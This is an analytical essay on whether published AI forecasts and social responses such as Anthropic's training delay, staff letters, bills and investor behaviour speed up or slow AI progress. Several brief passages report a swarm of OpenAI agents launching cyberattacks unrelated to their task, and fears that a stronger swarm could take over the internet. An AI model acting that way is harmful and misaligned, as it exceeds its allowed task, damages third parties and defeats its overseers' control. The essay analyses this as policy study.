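In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task. The incident was named after one of the targets, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

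Both reasons are conditions, which Amodei supports with company reports and METR's investigation of the attack. He cites no outside forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. A prediction still matters to his argument, because the attack did little economic damage. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because this prediction is his own, acting on it is ordinary planning rather than a response to a published forecast.

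The timing also suggests that conditions mattered more than forecasts. Campaigners were already asking for a pause in 2023, but Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful AI. By 2026 the models had changed, but so had published forecasts. The AI Futures Project had shortened its timelines that April, so the timing doesn't rule out some influence from forecasts.

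In an essay on policy, Amodei does argue from a trend. He cites scaling laws, which relate an AI's abilities to the computing power used to train it, and expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if those laws hold for another year or two.

On November 30, Amodei announced two measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable.

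The stated reasons for the two measures differ. Amodei said the delay would give Anthropic time to improve its security and its models' alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The waiting period is aimed at AI that can build its own successors without human help, which doesn't exist yet but which Amodei thinks may be possible in the near future. Anthropic has also asked other companies to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models reach that point, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*.

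Both measures are small damping responses. Amodei wants a law requiring a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has voluntarily adopted only 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that these waits add up to 84 days over six generations of models, which he considers wholly inadequate. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that the AI Futures Project expects the six-week delay to matter even less than the waiting period would if Anthropic kept it up.

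Competition helps explain why Anthropic did not do more. A reader's comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) illustrates this with rough numbers. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things will go well if it builds advanced AI quickly, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely, even though Anthropic considers a 20% chance of failure terrible.

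Another reader asked whether the delay was a response to anything. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models, it might have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because it depends on what Anthropic would otherwise have done.

Anthropic may also be reacting to rules it expects. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for restrictions are building and that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift. Amodei describes Anthropic's measures as first steps toward following the legislation he proposes. A company that expects such a law might adopt a mild version early to prepare for it or influence its terms.

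### The employees' letter

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a later total of 1,324 signatories.

The signatories' main reason is a prediction by the leading companies, which believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories work on that research, so they are partly describing what they see every day. In a personal comment, Matthew Rahtz, who works on AI at Google, called the recent pace of progress "a shock". Stephanie Chan, also at Google, wrote that she kept being surprised no matter how often she updated her predictions. Both seem to have reacted to AI progressing faster than they had forecast.

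The employees' letter asked for the ability to slow AI development later, a more modest request than some coverage implied. Gold, reporting for CNN, wrote that they had urged the government to slow development. Mowshowitz (2026) also emphasizes this distinction in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter doesn't slow progress directly, though it could make a later slowdown easier.

Mowshowitz cites a July 28 count in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The staff totals came from LinkedIn, so these shares are approximate. They also don't show what the other employees thought, and the organizers seem to have focused on senior people.

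The letter involved company leaders as well as staff. Amodei signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped with the wording. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman had also discussed with White House officials the need to slow AI development "as the models get more capable", which again describes a response to conditions.

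### Warnings and votes

On Tuesday, September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, posted on X that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". By Friday, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, according to Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026).

AI can hardly have improved much in three days, so this is fairly good evidence that a published prediction changed what politicians said. But Coxon's post contained no quantitative model. It probably drew attention because Coxon had quit the company after four months and given up equity, and because several current employees agreed. The attack by OpenAI's agents was also recent, so the same warning might have had less effect a year earlier.

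Amodei's September essay appeared within days of Coxon's post, so pressure from his employees may be another reason for its timing. He doesn't mention such pressure as one of his two concerns.

The proposals in Congress would mostly damp AI progress:

- Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill that would require developers to build a human-activated "kill switch" into AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders wanted candidates to start talking about the issue immediately, as Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, reports.
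- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers of Congress, showed little urgency. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centers. By early December, members had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

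The warning also had the opposite effect on at least one senior Democrat, who told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility. A forecaster who wants a prediction to be self-defeating has to consider that a more alarming number may lead some officials to act and others to stop listening.

Lawmakers may respond more to voters than to any forecast. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *how ai becomes a political crisis* expected them to wait for polls taken after the November elections and to act in 2027 if the polls showed that people cared about AI.

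Voters may be reacting to local conditions rather than to AI forecasts. In November 2026, they sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, as Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. Opponents cite utility bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Voters can have these concerns without a view on when superintelligence will arrive, but their opposition could slow AI progress by making it harder to add computing power.

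### From AI 2027 to AI 2040

*AI 2027* ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez and Cox say millions of people read it, including Vance.

Vice President JD Vance discussed AI with the columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025, in Interesting Times' *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025). He treated a pause in AI development as conceivable if AI threatened to escape human control, but worried that pausing could leave the United States behind China. Some readers of *AI 2027* took this as proof that the scenario had failed to persuade him. Others found it remarkable that a vice president had not dismissed the idea.

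The worry about China probably did not come from the scenario, because US officials had treated new technologies as a contest with China for more than a decade. Vance read the scenario, so a forecast did reach someone with power. To show that it had an effect, one would have to identify a decision that Vance would have made differently without it.

A month after *AI 2027* appeared, Leicht argued in *Powerless Predictions* that forecasts had barely influenced policy work, even among the advocates closest to the forecasters. For example, advocates had failed to foresee that AI's growing economic value would change politicians' incentives. They also supported rules based on the amount of computing power used to train a model, though this was becoming a less precise guide to what the model could do.

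Leicht blames this partly on a lack of people who turn forecasts into political strategy. He also thinks that AI policy moves mainly in short windows after events such as the first major misuse of AI or the first visible job losses. Forecasts can help advocates prepare for these windows, and he suggests that each organization bet on one specific prediction about how AI will develop.

His evidence is mostly about advocates, so it does not show that officials ignore forecasts. It also predates the events of 2026, which fit his account of windows fairly well. On September 30, after the attack and the insiders' warnings, Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he puts the chance that companies will automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. But he spends more of his five minutes on what AI systems already do, and repeatedly mentions the Hugging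 Face attack. Because the senators heard the forecast together with evidence of current problems, even one who changed position might not know which was more persuasive.

By then the AI Futures Project had moved from forecasting toward recommending. It calls its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the scenario, the United States and China agree on a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 without decisive action by the two governments. Kokotajlo told Axios that recommending a good policy was worthwhile even if "your audience is probably not going to listen" (Axios, *First look*).

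The 2030 and 2040 dates are like the flood forecasts without and with barriers, so government action does not make the 2030 date false. The 2040 date is harder to interpret because the scenario is built around a deal that its authors want and think is plausible enough to aim for, so it isn't an estimate of when superintelligence would arrive under an average treaty.

*AI 2040* considers responses to rules in some detail. Lawfare describes its approach as "scenario scrutiny", or testing a policy by working through how it might work in practice. One reader objected that limits on large data centers could fail if researchers found much more efficient ways to train AI. Another replied that the plan also includes significant attempts to slow research on algorithms. The first reader described the same problem that Lucas raised about economic policy. If a relationship between computing power and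 AI progress was estimated while companies could freely buy chips, it might change once a treaty gave researchers a stronger reason to use fewer chips.

### Investors and the supply of computing power

Investors' expectations can make AI progress more likely because investors help pay for the computers it requires. If they expect an AI company to earn large profits, its share price rises, and it can raise the same amount of money by selling fewer shares. The company can then buy more computing power and build better AI, which may raise expectations again.

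Soros described a similar loop in the conglomerate boom, where high share prices mostly moved existing earnings from one group of shareholders to another. Computing power, however, can produce better technology, so an AI boom could leave lasting progress even if investors overestimated the profits and lost money.

Ortutay reports that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Kokotajlo cites estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development. If Anthropic spent $10 billion of the proceeds on computing power and kept using half for research and development, about $5 billion would go toward building later models.

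Share prices reflect investors' expectations of future profits, even if those investors never read a forecast. Suppose a company earns $20 billion a year and investors want a 10% annual return. If they expected its profits to stay the same forever, they would value it at $20 billion / 0.1 = $200 billion. If they value it at $1 trillion, the other $800 billion depends on future growth.

This makes the loop plausible, but doesn't show that published forecasts drive it. Investors might form their expectations from an AI company's sales, or from using its products. A better test is whether share prices move when a forecast appears. Researchers usually remove the effect of the wider market first:

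unusual return = actual return − β × (market return),

where β measures how strongly the share normally moves with the market. Suppose an AI company's shares rise 6% on the day of an optimistic forecast, the market rises 1%, and β is 2. The unusual return is 4%. If the shares often move by 4% in a day for no clear reason, one such rise is very weak evidence, and a researcher would need many forecasts to find an effect.

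The market's reaction to Anthropic's announcement is also hard to interpret. The company's shares jumped on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Investors may have thought that more caution lowered the risk of an accident or of harsher regulation, considered a six-week pause too short to matter, or liked Amodei's call for laws that would also bind his rivals. One company's share price on one day can't show which explanation is right, and other news might have moved it too.

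If the higher price lasted, companies could raise money for computing power more cheaply, and investors' response would partly offset the slowdown that caused it. Investors can also slow progress by losing confidence. They then supply less money, companies buy fewer chips, and the slower progress seems to justify their doubts.

### The charge that forecasts fuel a race

A guest on the Cognitive Revolution podcast (*Nathan Goes to China #3*) accuses *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 work that also predicted rapid AI progress, of making the race they describe more real. Leicht thinks this suspicion is well justified, though he sees little effect on policy work. Both can be true, because a forecast could influence companies or investors without producing good legislation.

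How the charge would work depends on what each side wants. Suppose two countries each decide whether to slow down or race. The table shows how much the first country values each outcome, and the second country's values mirror these.

| First country's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If p is the chance that the rival races, slowing down is better when

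10(1 − p) > 8(1 − p) + 4p,

which means that p must be below one third. If each country puts p at 25%, both slow down. If a widely read forecast of a race raises both estimates to 40%, both race, and the forecast comes true.

Now suppose that racing against a rival that slows down is worth 12 instead of 8. Racing is then better whatever p is, so a forecast about the rival doesn't change the best choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the term Axios uses for the AI companies' position. If Axios is right, the companies would race with or without *AI 2027*, at least until someone could enforce an agreement. The employees who signed the letter seem to see the problem similarly, since they say competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

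A forecast can also change how people value the outcomes. An early date may make winning look more urgent, while a warning of extinction makes it look less so. In the original table, if a race between the two countries is worth −5 instead of 4, slowing down is better at every p. *AI 2027* contains both an early date and a terrible ending, so readers could take opposite lessons from it. Vance's remarks about losing control of AI and losing to China reflect both concerns.

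The forecasters have responded mostly with policy recommendations. Kokotajlo told senators that Anthropic and OpenAI were already racing each other toward superintelligence, and urged the government to intervene. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. He would resume research only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

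This makes it unfair to call the forecasters supporters of a race, but it doesn't fully answer the charge, because a reader can believe the forecast date and ignore the advice. Lifland's own fallback plan also depends on not losing to China, the concern that most easily leads people to treat a warning as a reason to hurry.

Companies' own products seem a more likely cause of the race than any essay. A company can lose customers to a better model within weeks, whether or not its managers have read a forecast. Amodei concedes that when Anthropic is ahead, it accelerates the whole field, though he thinks its lead also encourages rivals to copy its safety practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the same strategy pushes others to race toward superintelligence.

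### Separating forecasts from capabilities

Forecasters change their predictions when AI improves, so officials and investors usually encounter new capabilities and new forecasts at about the same time. If r is the correlation between two possible causes, the uncertainty (variance) of a standard estimate of either one's effect is multiplied by

1 / (1 − r²).

When r is 0.95, this is about 10, so a researcher would need roughly ten times as many cases as they would if the two were unrelated. There have been only a few major decisions to study. The table lists some other explanations that researchers would have to rule out before attributing a decision to a published forecast.

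| Response | Effect on AI progress | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay and waiting period | Damping | Faster progress, the attack, expected laws, the normal training schedule |
| Employees' letter | None directly | What employees saw at work, support from company leaders |
| Calls for action in Congress | Damping if they become law | The attack, Coxon's resignation, the coming elections |
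| Votes against data centers | Damping | Utility bills, water use, pollution |
| Investment in AI companies | Amplifying | Current sales, experience with the products |

Dividing the credit between a forecast and an incident may also be impossible in principle. Suppose a bill has a 5% chance of passing with neither, 10% with only a forecast, 15% with only an incident, and 40% with both. The forecast adds 5 percentage points if there is no incident and 25 if there is one, so no single number describes its effect. Leicht's windows would work like this, because a forecast that nobody acts on in a year without an incident could shape how officials understand an attack the next year.

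Forecast changes unrelated to new AI progress would provide better evidence of whether forecasts affect decisions. Suppose the AI Futures Project found an error in its code and moved its dates by two years. If companies changed their spending plans or lawmakers withdrew their bills soon afterward, the forecast would be the likely cause. The project's past changes of method are less useful because the forecasters usually updated for recent progress at the same time. Researchers could also run the opposite test by measuring how people react to an unexpected incident before forecasters publish anything new.

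Researchers could also run an experiment in which they brief one randomly chosen group of legislative staff on what AI can do now and give another group the same briefing plus a forecast. Comparing the policies the two groups support would measure the forecast's effect on staff opinion. The result might not predict how the legislators they work for would vote, since donors, party leaders and constituents also influence those votes.

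Documents could help show whether a forecast changed a particular decision. An internal Anthropic memo giving a specific outside forecast as the reason for moving a training date would be much stronger evidence than a public essay. But managers might cite the forecast to justify a decision they had already made, so drafts from before and after the forecast's publication would be more informative.

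Knowing what caused a response doesn't show whether it slowed AI. Kokotajlo suggests looking at measured progress toward automating AI research, which should fall below its earlier trend if companies are really slowing down. That would help expose empty promises, but progress could also slow because research had become harder. Comparing a company that waits with one that doesn't would account for obstacles that affect both, but it would understate the effect if the second company slowed down too. Comparisons of neighboring towns during lockdowns have the same weakness.

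## How far omitted responses could move an AI forecast

A modeler can estimate how far a response would move the date of an AI milestone without knowing what caused the response. Published estimates range from two days for a short delay in training to about ten years in a scenario where the United States and China agree to slow down.

### A date that changes the pace

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose a milestone needs 6 units of progress and AI companies make 2 units a year. A forecaster who ignores people's responses will publish a date 3 years away. But suppose people react to the published date, so that a date T years away changes the pace to

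2 × (1 − c/T).

A nearer date causes a stronger reaction, and c sets its strength and direction. The milestone now takes 6 / [2 × (1 − c/T)] years to arrive. The forecast is self-consistent if this equals T, which gives

T = 3 + c.

If c is 1, the response is damping. The pace falls to 1.5 units a year, so with 6 units to go, the self-consistent date is 4 years away. If c is −0.5, the response is amplifying, perhaps because investors hurry to fund the leading company. The pace rises to 2.4 units a year, and the self-consistent date is 2.5 years away.

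This correction helps only if the forecaster knows the sign of c. The table shows when the milestone arrives for each of three published dates.

| Published date | Arrival if c = 1 | Arrival if c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 5.0 years | 2.5 years |
| 3 years | 4.5 years | 2.6 years |
| 4 years | 4.0 years | 2.7 years |

If the response is amplifying, a forecaster who ignores it and publishes a forecast of 3 years will be off by about 0.4 years. In the same case, a forecaster who corrects for a damping response and publishes 4 years will be off by 1.3 years.

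A correction with the right sign can still be too strong. If c is really 0.2, publishing a forecast of 4 years gives an error about four times as large as publishing one of 3 years.

Nobody has measured c for a real AI forecast. Researchers have instead modeled what would happen if companies or governments took particular steps, regardless of what prompted those steps.

### Pauses and waiting periods

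The AI Futures Project used its model to estimate the effects of Anthropic's two measures and of the longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. According to Lifland, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

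A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day version would postpone them by about 2 and 4 weeks, respectively. These figures are medians of wide distributions. The estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

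Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence (ASI). They estimated a delay of 126 days for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The longer delay is about a third of a year, whereas Amodei had hoped that slowing down could gain "even an extra year or two".

Waiting slows research only a little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose each new model makes research 20% faster than the one before. In 60 days with the older model, researchers do the work they could have done in 50 days with the new one, so they lose 10 days. If the new model doubled the pace, they would lose 30. The rule therefore delays research most when AI is speeding it up the most, which is also when the rule's supporters most want more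 time.

A company may also make up lost time after a pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple possibilities. In one, progress resumes at its old rate, and a six-month pause makes every later milestone six months late. In the other, the company catches up with where it would have been, so a milestone two years later might not be late at all. The actual delay is probably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where.

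*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) explains why catching up is possible. It examines a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for companies to agree on limits based partly on how well their models predict text. Companies under such a limit could keep discovering better algorithms without using them. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, this unused progress (the "overhang") could produce a burst of improvement. Rivals could also steal the unused algorithms while the limit was in place.

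Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the later burst outweighs the benefit of the extra time. The burst might also not happen if the limits last or companies lift them gradually.

### Slower growth in computing power

A fall in investment could have a much larger effect than a short pause, because AI companies need money to keep adding computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from the fact that METR's time horizon and OpenAI's computing power for research and training both grew at roughly constant rates until 2025. They assume that algorithms improve through experiments, and that the supply of computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. From this they derive

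future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth).

If computing power grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but differ in how much training they received. A given proportional increase in training compute lengthened the time horizon by a similar proportion in both families, although the gains tapered off somewhat for the largest models. They consider this result consistent with their theory but not decisive.

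They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI that succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person a month is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, the delay is 7 years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them comes after spending growth slows.

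AI has since improved much faster than in either version of this forecast. By November 2026 the horizon was about a working week and was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach a working month after two more doublings, which would take about seven months, until mid-2027.

The formula could still help estimate the effect of a loss of investment. Going from a 40-hour task to a 2,000-hour one, about a working year, takes 5.6 doublings, or 20 months at the recent rate. If investors lost confidence and computing power grew half as fast from now on, the same increase would take about 41 months.

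But this could overstate the delay. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of researchers never limits progress, so in their model, AI that does researchers' work cannot speed up progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself faster and faster without more chips. METR's guess that AI caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic is evidence against that assumption.

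### Compared with revising the model

When the AI Futures Project replaced its AI 2027 timelines model in December 2025, its date for a superhuman coder moved 3 to 5 years later. AI Futures Project attributes this mostly to better modeling, not to new evidence about AI. It breaks down the five-year version of the shift as follows:

- About 2 years came from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone. The old model had not properly allowed for software improvements getting harder to find. It also overestimated how much weaker AI systems would speed up research, partly because of a bug.
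- About 1 year came from new parameter estimates, mostly for how the time horizon grows.
- About 1 year came from projecting slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff.
- About 1 year came from including the computing power that experiments need.

The table puts these estimates side by side. All of them come from models, and no one has observed any of these delays.

| Change | Milestone | Later by |
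|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Slower growth in computing power from about 2028 | Month-long tasks at 50% reliability | About 4 years |
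| Revising the AI 2027 timelines model | Superhuman coder | 3–5 years |

The revision moved the date 18 to 30 times as far as the longer waiting period would. A single technical choice can move it as far. Kokotajlo found that his model's date for an Automated Coder would be 5 years later if the time horizon grew exponentially, instead of each doubling coming faster than the last.

For forecasters who expect only mild measures like Anthropic's, leaving those measures out is therefore a small error compared with the model's other uncertainties. The same isn't true of investment, whose projected growth is part of the item on computing power and staff. Revising that item moved the date by about a year, even though the forecasters only changed a series they had fixed in advance.

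Governments could also do far more than require a waiting period. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States could gain at most a year or so by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. In the group's AI 2040 scenario, an agreement delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

A forecaster who publishes only a median can easily miss a response of this kind. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a treaty that delays a milestone by ten years. That possibility adds one year to the average date but may barely move the median, because in 90% of cases nothing changes. It mainly raises the chance that the milestone comes very late.

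### Whether fast progress restrains itself

Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress* that many forecasts omit a response that slows AI progress and grows stronger the faster AI advances. "Homeostatic" means self-regulating, like body temperature. He identifies three sources of friction.

Leicht considers strain inside AI companies the weakest of the three effects. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular needs many more people to run it, sell it and handle legal problems, and he thinks this growth can damage the culture that produced its breakthroughs.

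Companies also have to divide their chips between developing new models and running existing ones. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, so the supply of computing power in a given year is mostly fixed well beforehand. If AI becomes much more useful in the meantime, customers will want more of that supply. Suppose an AI agent works twice as long on each task and people use it twice as often. It would then need four times as much computing power. Even if each hour of its work came to need only a third as much computing power as before, total demand would still rise by a third.

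The third source is public backlash, which Leicht expects to be worse when change is sudden. The automation of weaving came quickly and led to violent uprisings, but farming changed slowly enough for many workers to find other jobs. He thinks politicians would have strong incentives to crack down on AI if it quickly displaced workers.

Leicht doesn't say how many years this adds to a forecast, but the damping formula y = u / (1 − b) can illustrate the effect of such friction. Suppose better technology would double the pace of progress without friction, but every 10 points of added pace cause friction that removes 5. Then b is −0.5 and the pace still rises by 67%. The pace would return to its old level only if the friction kept building for as long as the pace stayed above that level.

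Backlash might build over time, since people who lose their jobs may stay angry. But the chip shortage probably eases, because customers' payments for AI help fund more chips. A popular AI product can therefore slow research this year by using scarce chips, then speed it up two years later.

In 2026, voters turned against data centers and members of Congress proposed strict laws, much as Leicht would expect. Yet AI progress sped up over the same period. It might have sped up more without these frictions, but they haven't held it to anything like a constant pace.

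Leicht recognized that AI could escape the loop by speeding up its own development. He was skeptical because he doubted that a lack of capable engineers was holding companies back, and he thought a shortage of chips would still limit faster research. He conceded that his argument might not persuade readers who expected a software-driven intelligence explosion. METR's findings at Anthropic make that exception look more important than it did when he wrote.

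### Competition and late responses

Companies have strong reasons to keep going even if the public would prefer them to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) describes a race for market share and investors' money and points out that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei called for restraint. The company was preparing to sell shares and claimed its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

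In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is much longer than the estimate of 2 to 3 days, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic could lose six weeks of sales from a new model while its researchers lose almost no time.

Companies may be able to restrain one another if they expect to keep competing for a long time. The AI Futures Project suggests that risk assessments trusted by every company could create something like a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each company slows down a little as long as the others do. It calls this arrangement very fragile, because any one company could restart the race.

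The payoffs from the earlier example of two countries show why. Two rivals that both slow down get 10 each per round, and two that both race get 4. One that races while the other slows down gets 12. Suppose there is a chance d of another round after each one, and that a company whose rival breaks the agreement races from then on. Slowing down is the better choice if

10 / (1 − d) > 12 + 4d / (1 − d),

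which means that d must be above 25%. If breaking the agreement is worth 40 instead of 12, because the winner might build superintelligence first, d must be above 83%. A company that thinks the next round will settle the race has little reason to cooperate.

Governments can change these payoffs, but they may act too late. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, who takes a full day to say hello in *The Lord of the Rings*. He notes that AI could hardly program four years earlier but now does most of the coding at the leading companies.

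A late response affects only the progress that remains. If a milestone is T months away and a law cuts the pace by a share s after L months, the delay is

(T − L) × s / (1 − s).

Suppose the milestone is 18 months away and the law halves the pace. The delay is 12 months if the law takes effect after 6 months, 6 months if it takes effect after 12, and nothing if it takes effect after 18.

Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. He thinks a pause or aggressive slowdown may have to come within 6 to 12 months to prevent a catastrophe, and that most non-technical work on AI safety is unlikely to produce results that soon. If he is right about the date, a model that omits slow political responses could still give a fairly accurate forecast. The omission would matter much more in a forecast of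 a milestone in 2040.

### Limits of the epidemic analogy

Someone who stays home during an epidemic is less likely to get sick, whatever the neighbors do, so people have a selfish reason to be cautious, and it gets stronger as the disease spreads. An AI company that holds back alone loses customers to its rivals and is still exposed to any dangerous systems they build. As the danger grows, a company may become more willing to join an agreement without becoming more willing to stop by itself.

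Restraint has some private benefits. A company that improves its security before training a new model makes the model harder to steal, and may avoid being responsible for the next serious attack. Amodei also says many recruits chose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice once those recruits told them why. Mowshowitz likes this effect but worries that candidates might cite a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much it matters.

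When a leader in AI slows down, its rivals can slow down too, because they learn from its models. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. A US pause would therefore be more effective than you would expect from the lead alone, though a pause by one US company would be less effective if its American rivals kept going.

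Epidemics also give people repeated chances to react. If they become cautious two weeks too late, they can still reduce the rest of the wave and respond sooner to the next one. A company that automates AI research can't easily unlearn how to do it. Caution after that point could still affect how people use the technology, but not the date the forecaster was trying to predict.

An epidemic model's rule that caution rises with deaths also depends on people seeing a frequent signal, such as a daily death toll. The rule has no obvious equivalent for AI. The public may not see progress inside an AI company until the company releases a product. AI could also become far more dangerous without causing much harm along the way, which might leave the public with little to react to until very late.

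### Limits of the market analogy

Financial markets respond to forecasts much faster than AI development does. In the laboratory market with amplifying feedback, raising everyone's forecast by 1 raised the price by about 0.95 in the same round. A published AI date acts through budgets, hiring and construction, which take longer to change. In the toy model, moving a self-consistent date by a year moves the actual arrival by only c/3 years, or four months when c is 1, and even that may overstate the effect.

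Chip orders add to the delay. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can rent enough computing power for a modest training run within days, but buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year. If investors panic in March, chips the company ordered in February may still arrive in August. By contrast, a fund that has to repay its lenders may sell its shares within hours of the panic.

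A loss of investor confidence could still do lasting damage to AI progress. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid growth in investment has sustained recent progress, and that a pause would probably scare investors away and cause an "AI winter". If so, a pause meant to last six months could delay progress by years, because markets would amplify the slowdown.

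That is possible, but wolajacy offers little evidence that a pause would have this effect. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its six-week delay, but that delay was too short to show how investors would react if several companies stopped training for a year.

Even a crash that slowed progress for years would not reduce AI capabilities, because the trained models would still work and researchers would still know how to build them.
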